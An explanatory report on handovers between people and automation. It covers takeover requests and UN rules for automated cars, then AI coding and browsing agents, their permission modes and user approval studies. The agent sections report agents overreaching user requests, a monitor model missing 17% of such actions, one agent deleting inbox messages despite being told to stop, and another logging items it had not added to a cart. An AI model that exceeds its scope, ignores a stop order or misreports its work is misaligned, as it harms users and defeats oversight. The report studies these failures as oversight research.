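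One researcher coded all the interviews, though she discussed her interpretations with colleagues, and the analysis cannot measure how much each influence matters. But the owners' survey supports the same conclusion. Tesla's and Nissan's systems required hands on the wheel, yet 45% of Tesla owners and 38% of Nissan owners thought they could drive hands-free for 30 seconds or longer. GM's and Ford's systems did allow hands-free driving on certain roads, but 59% of GM owners and 46% of Ford owners thought the systems were not designed for long periods of hands-free driving. The owners surveyed had owned their cars for more than a year on average and mostly used the system on every trip or nearly every trip. Everyday use had not corrected their beliefs, perhaps because a driver can go months without meeting a situation that would show a belief is wrong.

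According to Novakazi, airlines have taught pilots since the 1970s how automation works and how it changes their role, which has greatly reduced the number of such misunderstandings. Car buyers mostly get a manual, which many find too technical to use. She cites a proposal for clearer names and for training at the point of sale.

Practice may help more than explanation. All the drivers in the experiment by Monsaingeon and colleagues completed a tutorial on the system's limits before driving. In the first session, when the steering assistance cut out on roads with no lane markings, both groups still strayed an average of 1.42 metres from the middle of the lane. By the last session, after more of these failures, the average had fallen to 1.07 metres. Some of that gain may have come from getting used to the simulator, but the result still suggests that new owners should practise a few takeovers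 in safe conditions, including one in which only part of the automation switches off.

### How much to ask of the person

All of these choices depend on what the designer expects of the person between handovers. The designer can keep drivers engaged throughout by having them keep a hand on the wheel and share the steering. A driver who is already steering has less to resume, and the students who kept a hand on the wheel missed far fewer obstacles. *When Context Dominates* suggests that a controlled mental task might keep drivers more consistently ready than supervision alone. But people buy automation to do less. In each group of the insurers' survey, between 66% and 76% of owners preferred to let the system handle things on its own, and fewer than one in five wanted to be involved in steering. Drivers also have little to do on a straight motorway.

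The second option is to let people disengage fully and give them a long time to return. This suits a motorway exit, which the car can announce minutes ahead. For unplanned events, the time available depends heavily on speed. A car that detects an obstacle 360 metres away can give ten seconds' notice at 130 km/h, but more than 21 seconds at 60 km/h. Full disengagement is therefore much easier to justify in a traffic jam than on an open motorway, where a driver who is slow to take over could easily need more than ten seconds.

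The third option is to remove the need for a human fallback, as at Level 4. The person's readiness then matters only if they choose to drive, and *Survey and synthesis of state of the art in driver monitoring* (2021) assumes that the car would check their state before letting them take over. This is the safest arrangement for someone who may be asleep, but the car must be able to stop safely anywhere its operational design domain allows it to drive. A manufacturer that cannot meet that requirement at motorway speed has a better case for keeping the driver's hands on the wheel than for letting them read and calling them back at ten seconds' notice.

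## What regulation requires of a handover

Many countries will not approve a car for sale until its handovers meet a legal minimum, which limits how manufacturers can settle these trade-offs. United Nations Regulation 157 sets that minimum in detail for Level 3 cars. It covers motorway-type roads, which exclude pedestrians and cyclists and have a barrier between the two directions of traffic. Its term for a takeover request is "transition demand".

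### The request at Level 3

The deadline for the request depends on its cause.

| Cause | When the car must issue the request |
|---|---|
| Planned event, such as a motorway exit | Early enough for the car to stop before the event if nobody responds |
| Unplanned event, such as roadworks | On detecting it |
| System failure | Immediately on detecting it |
| Driver out of the seat | After one second |
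| Driver's seat belt unbuckled | Immediately |
| Driver apparently unable to take over | Within 15 seconds of starting to warn the driver |

If nobody responds, the car must carry out a minimum risk manoeuvre, which normally begins no sooner than ten seconds after the request. It should aim to brake at no more than 4 m/s². A car that keeps travelling at 130 km/h (36 m/s) for those ten seconds and then brakes at that rate covers:

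36 × 10 + 36²/(2 × 4) = 522 m

For a motorway exit, the request must therefore come at least 522 metres ahead, unless the car slows down while it waits.

Roadworks come with no such guarantee. A car approved for 130 km/h needs to detect obstacles only 150 metres ahead, a distance it covers in about four seconds. Braking at 5 m/s² takes 130 metres, so the car must start braking within about half a second of detecting the closure. The regulation requires the car to be able to stop behind a blocked lane by itself. The ten seconds are the minimum time the car waits for the driver to take over, and it may reach the hazard much sooner.

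The request must combine a visual signal with sound or vibration, and include a picture of hands on a steering wheel. Within four seconds, the car must escalate the warning and add vibration if it was not already using it. Meanwhile, the system keeps driving. It may slow down, but it may stop only if the road requires it or if a brief warning jolt of the brakes at low speed brings the car to a halt. If there is a severe failure, the car may begin the manoeuvre at once instead of waiting ten seconds.

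The car must also shut off any film or game on its own screens when it issues the takeover request. This doesn't stop drivers from using a handheld phone, which delays their takeover more than a hands-free task does.

### Is the driver able to respond?

Regulation 157 requires the car to check throughout the trip that the driver is available. The car must have detected at least two different signs of this in the last 30 seconds, such as blinking, deliberate head movement or use of the controls. Otherwise it warns the driver, and if the driver does not respond suitably within 15 seconds, it issues a takeover request.

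Suppose a driver faints just after passing the check, and the car uses the longest time allowed for each of these periods, then starts to stop at the earliest moment permitted. It would start to stop 55 seconds after the driver fainted, almost two kilometres down the road at 130 km/h. A camera that recognises closed eyes could react much sooner. But blinking and head movements show only that the driver is awake, not whether they have noticed the closed lane.

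The test is stricter once a request is under way. The driver can then end the automation by taking hold of the wheel, provided that the car confirms from the direction of the driver's gaze or head that the driver is paying attention. The driver can also use a dedicated switch at any time, but it must resist accidental presses and work only if the driver has control of the steering.

According to the regulation's introduction, the driver can always override the system, but the detailed rules allow exceptions. The system may weaken or suppress a driver's input if it calculates that the input would cause an imminent collision, and it may delay switching off during an emergency manoeuvre. This protects a startled driver who swerves towards a lorry, but it could also prevent a driver from avoiding something the sensors missed.

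### Driver assistance and the hands-off dispute

United Nations Regulation 171, in force since September 2024, governs driver assistance at SAE Level 2. At this level the driver stays responsible, so the car has to check that the driver is still supervising. ERTICO's *New UN regulation paves the way* reports that the regulation originally required drivers to keep their hands on the wheel and cars to give an alarm after the driver had not looked at the road for five seconds. Manufacturers must also make sure that drivers do not overestimate the system.

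Bocharov (2021) warned that when a driver must supervise a system, a poor one needs constant correction, while a very good one tempts the driver to stop supervising. Carmakers were already asking permission to offer hands-off driving and manoeuvres that the car starts itself, both of which increase that temptation.

In January 2026 a UN working party endorsed rules that allow a car to overtake without the driver's explicit confirmation. ETSC, a European road safety group that considers the change risky, reports in *UN endorsement of new assisted driving rules* (2026) that drivers may have their hands off the wheel while the car overtakes on motorways but must keep them on elsewhere, including in cities. An April proposal listed by GlobalAutoRegs (2026), a website that tracks vehicle rules, would let cars travel at up to 130 km/h on motorway-like roads without prompting drivers to put their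 hands on the wheel.

Removing the driver's confirmation moves the decision to overtake from Level 5 to Level 6 or 7 on Sheridan and Verplank's scale. The car then pulls out whether or not anyone has checked the mirror, whereas a car that needs confirmation stays in its lane if an inattentive driver doesn't respond. Even with confirmation, a driver who receives frequent proposals to overtake may start approving them by habit.

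To compensate, the proposed package includes stronger monitoring of disengaged drivers, physical tests and mandatory reporting once cars are in use, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R171* (2026). It is doubtful that better monitoring can replace a hand on the wheel. In the small experiment by Cabrall and colleagues, a hand on the wheel made more difference than where students looked, which is a reason to seek evidence about missed hazards as well as gaze.

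### The rules adopted in 2026

Regulation 157 covers only automated lane keeping. On 24 June 2026 the UN's vehicle forum adopted two broader texts on automated driving. *The UN GTR for ADS*, by the car-industry supplier AUTOCRYPT, explains that one is a global technical regulation, which countries write into their own law. The other, Regulation 185, would let countries recognise each other's approvals, but it was not yet in force in early December. In a notice dated 30 July, the United Nations (2026) gave the countries concerned six months to object, and the regulation fails if more than a fifth of them object.

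The new rules divide automated features into ADSF-1, which need a fallback user, as at SAE Level 3, and ADSF-2, which do not. Before an ADSF-1 feature hands over, it must verify that the user is ready. If no user is available or the user fails to respond, the car must bring itself to a "mitigated risk condition", the rules' term for a safe and controlled state.

The method of approval also differs. According to GlobalAutoRegs' *Draft Guidance and Interpretation Document for the ADS Regulations*, the new rules depend less on pass/fail tests than on the manufacturer's safety management, monitoring of cars in use, and a safety case, which is a documented argument that the system is safe. A safety case could justify a longer warning for a slower driver, whereas a fixed ten-second warning is the same for everyone. But Consumer Reports (2026), commenting on the draft to the US road safety regulator,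 warned that without independent evaluation a safety case could become a paperwork exercise.

Canada, Finland, the Netherlands and Norway, together with ETSC, already want to tighten the provisions on handovers, and submitted a set of changes in October (summarised in GlobalAutoRegs, 2026). They argue that the text does not clearly define when a handover started by the system begins. Under their proposal, an early notice to get ready would not count as the start, so a car could prepare the driver in stages without using up the time allowed for the takeover.

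They also want the car to reduce its control gradually as the user takes over, and to increase it again if the car starts to respond unsafely. The user would have to be in a position to operate the controls and have shown an appropriate response, which is a better test of readiness than contact with the wheel. Letting the car retake control is riskier, because the user may then be unable to get it back in time, as happened to some of Cabrall and colleagues' students.

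GlobalAutoRegs' *WP.29 Regulatory Project* records another proposal, made by Germany and the UK in December 2025, to allow automated driving to fall back to assisted driving, which Regulation 157 forbids. A person who had been reading would then have to supervise a Level 2 system, and might wrongly think the car was still responsible for watching the road.

On 30 July 2026, China published GB 44721-2026, which SESEC's *China Issues First Mandatory Standard for L3/L4 Automated Driving System* describes as the country's first mandatory standard for Level 3 and 4 automated driving. The standard takes effect on 1 July 2027, replaces a voluntary standard from 2024, and requires Level 3 systems to monitor whether the driver can take over. TechNode reports that it also covers notices to users and remote assistance.

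### When nobody responds

Under Regulation 157, a car whose driver does not respond to a request to take over must stop in the place that reduces risk most in the circumstances, which may be the hard shoulder or its own lane. It switches on its hazard lights, and after stopping it may not move again without manual input. The driver cannot reactivate the system until the car has been restarted.

To stop in its lane, a car needs only to steer straight and brake, but it then becomes an obstacle in traffic. A driver approaching from behind at 130 km/h, who takes 1.5 seconds to react and then brakes at 7 m/s², needs about 147 metres to stop. If fog limits visibility to 100 metres, that driver would hit the stationary car.

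Reaching the roadside avoids this but may require the car to cross other lanes, possibly with a failed sensor. The regulation generally requires the car to wait three seconds after starting the manoeuvre before it begins to change lane. The car should also aim not to force an approaching vehicle to brake harder than 3.7 m/s². If the shoulder is too narrow, the car may stop on the lane marking, partly in the traffic lane.

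Under Regulation 157, a system limited to 60 km/h may stop in its lane, but a faster one must be able to change lanes during the manoeuvre. The February 2026 draft of the Chinese standard was stricter. *China drafts new safety standards for autonomous driving systems* (2026) reports that the draft would have required every Level 3 system to be able to change lanes and park clear of traffic, and notes that this brings such cars closer to Level 4.

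A vehicle without a driver has nobody on board to call back. The European Commission therefore exempts fully automated vehicles from its requirement to monitor driver availability. Their operators may rely on people elsewhere, whose work a British paper from October 2026, also listed by GlobalAutoRegs, sorts into four kinds:

- Remote termination disables the automated feature until someone lifts the ban.
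- Remote fleet management involves observing vehicles without driving them.
- Remote assistance supplies information while the system goes on driving.
- Remote driving makes the distant person the driver.

Only remote driving is a takeover in the full sense. A remote driver has the usual difficulty of building up a picture of the traffic, and must do so through cameras and a data connection. A remote assistant who suggests a path for a stationary vehicle to follow has more time, but the vehicle still needs a safe response if the assistant does not answer. The British paper raises possible requirements for this case.

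Under draft guidance summarised by GlobalAutoRegs (2026), a car with a fallback user may also transfer control to that person when a police officer gives an instruction. Other strategies include remote intervention or letting the officer drive, so the person who takes over might never have used the system before.

### Who is liable during the handover?

At Level 2, switching modes changes the driver's legal position little, because the driver is responsible whether the assistance is on or off. At Level 3, the role of driver passes to the system. Britain's Vehicle Certification Agency describes an active automated lane-keeping system as being in primary control and performing the driving task instead of the driver. The FIA, the international motoring federation, holds in *First UN Global Regulations on Automated Driving Systems Adopted* that responsibility should not pass to the user while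 the system is driving.

Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 links handover to criminal liability. It calls the person in the seat the "user-in-charge" and generally protects them from prosecution for the way the car drives itself. They remain responsible for other matters, such as insurance. After a takeover request, the protection lasts until they take control or the transition period ends, whichever comes first.

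This gives the law a clear boundary, but a driver's awareness returns more gradually. Suppose the driver at the roadworks turns the wheel after four seconds and hits a car in the next lane two seconds later. The law treats the driver as driving at the time of the crash, yet Kuehn and colleagues found that a distracted driver may not have checked a mirror or the speedometer by then. A driver who responds promptly can therefore become liable before understanding the traffic, while one who waits stays protected for longer. A court could consider the circumstances when judging whether the driving was careless, but the boundary still gives drivers some reason to wait.

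A manufacturer has the opposite incentive, to have the system switch off just before a crash. Regulation 157 limits this by allowing an emergency manoeuvre to end only when the danger has passed or the driver has switched the system off. It also prohibits the system from deactivating just because a collision looks hard to avoid.

Disputes about the sequence depend on the car's records. The regulation requires a log of each activation, deactivation, takeover request, emergency manoeuvre, minimum risk manoeuvre and detected collision, with the cause where relevant. The log must also record when the car reduced or suppressed the driver's input. It preserves the order of events, but its timestamps are in whole seconds. A recorded gap of four seconds between request and takeover could have been from just over three to just under five seconds, a difference of about 70 metres travelled at 130 km/h.

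The required entries also omit much of what a court might ask about, such as where the driver was looking when the system switched off. The 2023 text does not list taking hold of the wheel after a request as a cause of deactivation, although the regulation permits drivers to take over that way.

Under a 2018 law in Britain, the insurer pays a person injured by a self-driving car without waiting for the argument over fault to end. It can then recover the money from whoever was at fault.

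The United States relies mainly on manufacturers to certify their own vehicles and on the regulator to investigate defects afterwards. Consumer Reports wants crash reports there to state whether the system had requested a takeover, begun to bring the vehicle to a safe stop or used remote help. It also wants companies to report the miles driven with the system on, since no one can tell from a crash count alone how often handovers go wrong.

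### Level 3 on the market

These rules help explain why BMW is dropping Level 3 from the 7 Series and why analysts expect Mercedes-Benz to withdraw it from two models. The original Regulation 157 capped the speed at 60 km/h, which made the system useful mainly in traffic jams, and even these slower systems were expensive. Since January 2023 a manufacturer has been able to seek approval for a car to drive itself at up to 130 km/h, but its sensors must then reach 150 metres ahead instead of 46, and the car must monitor traffic behind it and change lanes to reach a stopping place.

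The loosening of Regulation 171 gives manufacturers more commercial reason not to offer Level 3. They can sell a car that steers and overtakes by itself on a motorway while the driver remains liable. Compared with Level 3, the buyer loses the right to read while the car drives, but gets automation that works in more places. The two systems may feel much the same to the driver, which makes it easier to forget that the Regulation 171 system must be supervised.

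Some manufacturers are still pursuing Level 3. In December 2025 China's industry ministry approved the country's first two Level 3 cars, one limited to 50 km/h and the other to 80 km/h. General Motors announced in October 2025 that it would introduce "eyes-off" driving in 2028, starting with an electric Cadillac. At motorway speed, such a car will need to cope with a driver who takes longer to respond than the car takes to travel the distance its sensors cover.

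## Handover between people and AI software agents

People now switch between levels of automation in software as well as in vehicles. An AI agent is a program that uses a language model to carry out tasks, such as editing files, running commands or clicking through a website. Simpler coding assistants suggest the next few lines while a person types, so the person still does most of the work. An agent that plans and carries out a whole code repair takes actions that nobody listed in advance, and some of them could do damage. Developers of these agents therefore have to decide which actions need a person's permission. Many developers leave much of that choice to the user, which makes their agents a form of graded automation.

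### The modes of one coding agent

Claude Code, a coding agent from the AI company Anthropic, has six permission modes. Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode* sets out what the agent can do in each without asking.

| Mode | What runs without asking | What is left to the person |
|---|---|---|
| Manual | Reading files | Approving most other actions one by one |
| Accept edits | Reading, editing files and common file commands | Reviewing edits afterwards and approving other actions |
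| Plan | Reading and some exploratory commands | Approving a plan before any editing starts |
| Auto | Everything that background safety checks allow | Watching, interrupting and answering occasional requests |
| Don't ask | Only actions approved in advance | Writing the rules beforehand |
| Bypass permissions | Almost everything | Keeping the agent in an isolated environment |

Claude Code used to start in Manual mode by default, but by late November 2026 its newest versions started most interactive sessions in auto mode, where a second AI model reviews riskier actions instead of the user. On Sheridan and Verplank's scale, this moves the default from Level 5, where the computer needs approval to act, to about Level 7, where it acts and then informs the user.

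A status bar shows the active mode, and the user presses Shift+Tab to change it, but the documentation describes several features of the kind that confuse pilots and drivers. For example, if a plan is awaiting approval, Shift+Tab approves it rather than just changing the mode, and the agent starts editing. Auto mode also pauses on its own after the second model has blocked three actions in a row, or 20 in total, and the agent goes back to asking the person. Anthropic explains that approving the next action also switches auto mode back on.

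The status bar does not show everything that governs the agent. A user can type "don't push", meaning that the agent must not send its changes to the shared copy of the code, and the second model will then block such actions. But Claude Code condenses long conversations, which can remove that message and the restriction with it. The status bar shows auto mode before and after, although the second model may now allow a push it would have blocked earlier. The status bar therefore fails the same interface test as Degani's cruise control. Anthropic advises users who need a guarantee to set a fixed rule instead.

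### Levels based on the user's role

Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025), in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, grade agents by what is left for the user to do.

| Level | User's role | Who leads the work | How the user can intervene |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Operator | User | Controls everything and calls on the agent for help |
| 2 | Collaborator | Both | Edits the plan and can take over the agent's work at any time |
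| 3 | Consultant | Agent | Gives advice, pauses the agent and asks for changes |
| 4 | Approver | Agent | Answers when the agent is blocked or needs approval |
| 5 | Observer | Agent | Can only read the logs or use an emergency off-switch |

The paper illustrates the levels with one agent and one request, a report on how generative AI has affected the US economy. At Level 2, the user might analyse the data while the agent reads the literature. A Level 3 agent would ask what the user wants from the report, while a Level 4 agent would choose a format and ask only for a yes or no. The agent has the same abilities at every level, which supports the paper's main argument that autonomy is a design decision, separate from capability.

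Like the SAE levels, the agent levels describe what a design expects of a person. A Level 3 car must give up control when its user asks, but a Level 3 agent may offer no way to take over its work directly. The agent levels also include no time budget, because nothing in them depends on how quickly the user answers.

Claude Code spans several levels. In plan mode, the user is something like a consultant, and in auto mode, something like an approver. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026), a scheme for grading the risks of agents that organisations build for themselves, adopts the five levels and calls for stricter governance at the higher ones.

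Feng and colleagues propose that an outside body certify the highest level at which an agent may run. To find that level, testers would first let the agent work alone, then add human approvals, then human advice, until it reached a set success rate. This test blurs the distinction between autonomy and capability, because an agent that fails alone may lack the ability to do the task, or its designers may have made it wait for an answer.

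### How people use the modes

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) describes how people used Claude Code in late 2025 and early 2026, when new users still approved each action by default. A "turn" here lasts from when the agent starts working until it stops.

| Measure | Newer users | Experienced users |
|---|---|---|
| Sessions with every action approved automatically | About 20% (under 50 sessions) | Over 40% (by 750 sessions) |
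| Turns that the user interrupts | 5% (around 10 sessions) | About 9% |

Anthropic concludes that experienced users stop approving each step and instead let the agent run, intervening when something needs correcting. This is plausible, but the rise in interruptions is weaker evidence of careful monitoring than it looks. A user who approves each action can redirect the agent by refusing one instead of interrupting. Anthropic notes that experienced users may also set harder tasks. People who reach 750 sessions may also have differed at the outset from those who gave up after ten.

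In about 32% of interruptions, people gave the agent missing technical context or corrections. In another 17%, they interrupted because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much, and in 7% because it had already helped enough.

The agent also stopped on its own to ask questions, more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. On the most complex tasks, it stopped to ask more often than people interrupted it. Its most common reason for stopping was to offer a choice between approaches (35% of stops), while 11% of stops were to get approval or confirmation. An agent that can detect its own uncertainty could spare the person much of the monitoring, but these counts do not show whether this agent asked at the right moments.

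The median turn lasted about 45 seconds. The 99.9th percentile rose from under 25 minutes in October 2025 to over 45 minutes by January 2026. The share of work that nobody approves step by step has probably grown since auto mode became the default.

### How carefully people approve

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users accept 93% of permission prompts. That figure alone does not prove that users are careless, because if 93% of requests are harmless, someone who reads every one closely will also accept about 93%. The relevant measure is how many harmful requests users accept.

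Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, studied 113 people who did not work in software. Each supervised an assistant through a simulated day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the person had asked for, such as reading private messages or buying a lounge pass. One group decided whether to approve each action. For a second group, an AI model allowed some actions and referred the rest to the person. A third group first set standing rules of "allow", "ask" or "never" for four kinds of action.

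| Who decides | Prompts per person | Unrequested actions blocked | Unrequested actions approved when the person was asked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person, every time | 18.0 | 60% | 40% |
| Model first, then person | 10.0 | 54% | 46% |
| Person's standing rules | 10.9 | 40% | 67% |

The model referred all seven unrequested actions to people in the second group, who approved nearly half of them. The third group chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, which postponed most decisions until the action came up. They then approved two-thirds of the unrequested actions they saw.

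Some approvals may have been reasonable. Nearly everyone approved a call to the airport to confirm a flight, which many people would welcome from an assistant. Excluding that call, the approval rates fall to 32%, 40% and 61%, still high for actions such as permanently deleting an old timesheet. But participants had nothing real to lose, and some people in the third group joined later and were not randomly assigned. An 11-minute session also cannot show what happens after months of prompts.

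Longer use may well make people less careful. Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115. They warn that repeated approval may reflect fatigue, so a tool should not treat it as a lasting preference. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of problems with agents and files, and found that user review had contributed to 105. In 80 of these, users had turned on automatic approval, some to avoid hundreds of prompts in a session. In 31, the prompt gave them too little information. A prompt to run "setup.py", for example, looks routine but does not show what the script will do.

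A second model can review an agent's actions in place of a person, but it can also miss actions it should block. In Anthropic's tests, the reviewing model blocked only 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions, but missed 17% of 52 real actions that had gone too far. With only 52 cases, the true miss rate could plausibly be between 9% and 30%. In the cases it missed, the model usually identified the danger but wrongly inferred that the user had agreed to it. Anthropic considers this kind of review much safer than no checks, but arguably worse than careful approval by a person.

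### When an agent should ask

Fewer, better-timed requests might help. *When Should Users Check?* (Zhou, Roy and colleagues, 2025) compares checking an agent's work only at the end with checking it at chosen points along the way. The points are calculated with a model that minimises total time, given how long a check takes, how often each step fails and how long it takes to redo.

One task in the study was an eight-step shopping trip in which each step took the agent 20 seconds. Suppose the agent makes a mistake at step 2. If the user checks only at the end, the agent has to redo seven steps, which takes 140 seconds. A check after step 4 leaves three steps to redo, or 60 seconds, so it saves 80 seconds minus the time the check takes. If the mistake comes at step 7, the check after step 4 saves no time.

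The experiment, with 48 people and a simulated agent, followed this pattern. Intermediate checks cut the average time from 265 to 229 seconds, or by 13.5%. They shortened the time by about 29% when the error came early and 2% when it came in the middle, but lengthened it by 4.5% when the error came late. Of the 48 participants, 39 preferred having the checks.

These checks save less time when the agent makes fewer mistakes. The model of the shopping task used an assumed accuracy of 87.5% per step, which gives the agent a 34% chance of getting all eight steps right (0.875⁸). At 99% per step, the chance is 92%, and most checks would only add delay. Six of each participant's seven trials contained an error, so the measured saving would not apply to a much more reliable agent. The model also counts only time, so a permanently deleted file would be treated like any other step to redo. For this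 reason, Zhou and colleagues suggest exploring compulsory checks for high-stakes actions.

### Reading the record

A check helps only if the person can find the mistake. Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026), in *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, had 12 employees of a technology company supervise an agent that uses a web browser. Of 31 completed attempts at three everyday tasks, 16 ended with a wrong result. In one, the agent logged that it had put three items in a shopping cart, and the participant believed the log, but the cart held only two.

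The researchers then designed a display that showed the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. Another 12 people found errors faster with it, but their judgements were hardly more accurate, and when they missed an error they were more confident that the agent was right. People often accepted a wrong answer because the agent's process seemed reasonable. The groups were small, but the result is a reason not to judge a display by how quickly or confidently people use it. *Looks Fine to Me* (2026) therefore separately measures how carefully people think they checked, what they did to check, and whether they fixed the defect.

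In the experiment reported in *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (2025), people watching an agent live divided their attention between its written plan and its actions on a web page. They concentrated on interpreting the agent, so they were more likely to miss manipulative features of the page.

### How this differs from driving

An agent can usually wait for a person to respond. A permission request in Manual mode has no deadline, and the agent isn't moving toward a hazard while it waits, as a car might be. Stopping is normally the agent's minimal risk condition, although an agent that stops halfway through changing a live database could leave the database unusable. Takeover times measured in cars therefore have little relevance to agents.

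A driver who looks up can see the road, but someone returning to an AI agent has to work out what happened from a record that the agent partly wrote. If an agent takes one action every ten seconds for 45 minutes, the record contains 270 actions, and checking each for ten seconds would take another 45 minutes.

**Undoing mistakes.** Most of an agent's mistakes can be reversed, unlike most crashes. Anthropic estimated that 0.8% of actions by agents using its models were irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. If each action independently had that chance of being irreversible, a run of 100 actions would have a 55% chance of including at least one (1 − 0.992¹⁰⁰). The person's time budget for stopping such an action may be less than a second. Yan recounts that a safety researcher told an agent to confirm before acting, but it began deleting messages from her inbox and did not stop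 when she told it to. An agent has to ask the person before taking an irreversible action, because an interruption may come too late.

**Number of machines.** A driver supervises one car, but a developer may run several agents at once, which is more like supervising a fleet of drones. If each agent works for 45 seconds and then needs 15 seconds of attention, one person can keep at most four busy (60 ÷ 15). If the person also needs 15 seconds to recall what each agent was doing, the limit falls to 2.5 (75 ÷ 30). *ParallelPilot* (2026) found that 14 developers who regularly worked this way already felt burdened by coordinating and monitoring their agents.

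### What carries over from cars and cockpits

The best-supported parallel is that people check a machine less closely as they come to rely on it. The rise in automatic approval fits this, although Anthropic's data cannot show whether it reflects good judgement or complacency. Alerts probably also work better when they explain the possible consequences, since people cannot judge a command without knowing what it will do.

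Mode confusion is plausible, since Claude Code can change modes by itself and has a key that does different things at different times, but none of these studies counted how often users were wrong about the active mode. The studies also did not test the lumberjack effect, which would require comparing how people cope with the same failure after different degrees of automation. The decline in vigilance over a 40-minute drive may not apply to someone who can leave the agent running and review its work later.

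Loss of skill is the most important open question. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) extends Bainbridge's argument to agents, claiming that overseeing them weakens the skills that oversight requires. Some early evidence comes from a study by Balepur and colleagues, cited by Salerno and colleagues, in which students who used coding agents understood the code less well. Students are still learning, however, so the result may not apply to experienced programmers, who have more skill to draw on and to lose. Anthropic reports that Claude Code's users spend an average of 20 hours a week with it, so researchers could follow the same programmers for a year or more and test how well they find and fix faults without the agent.
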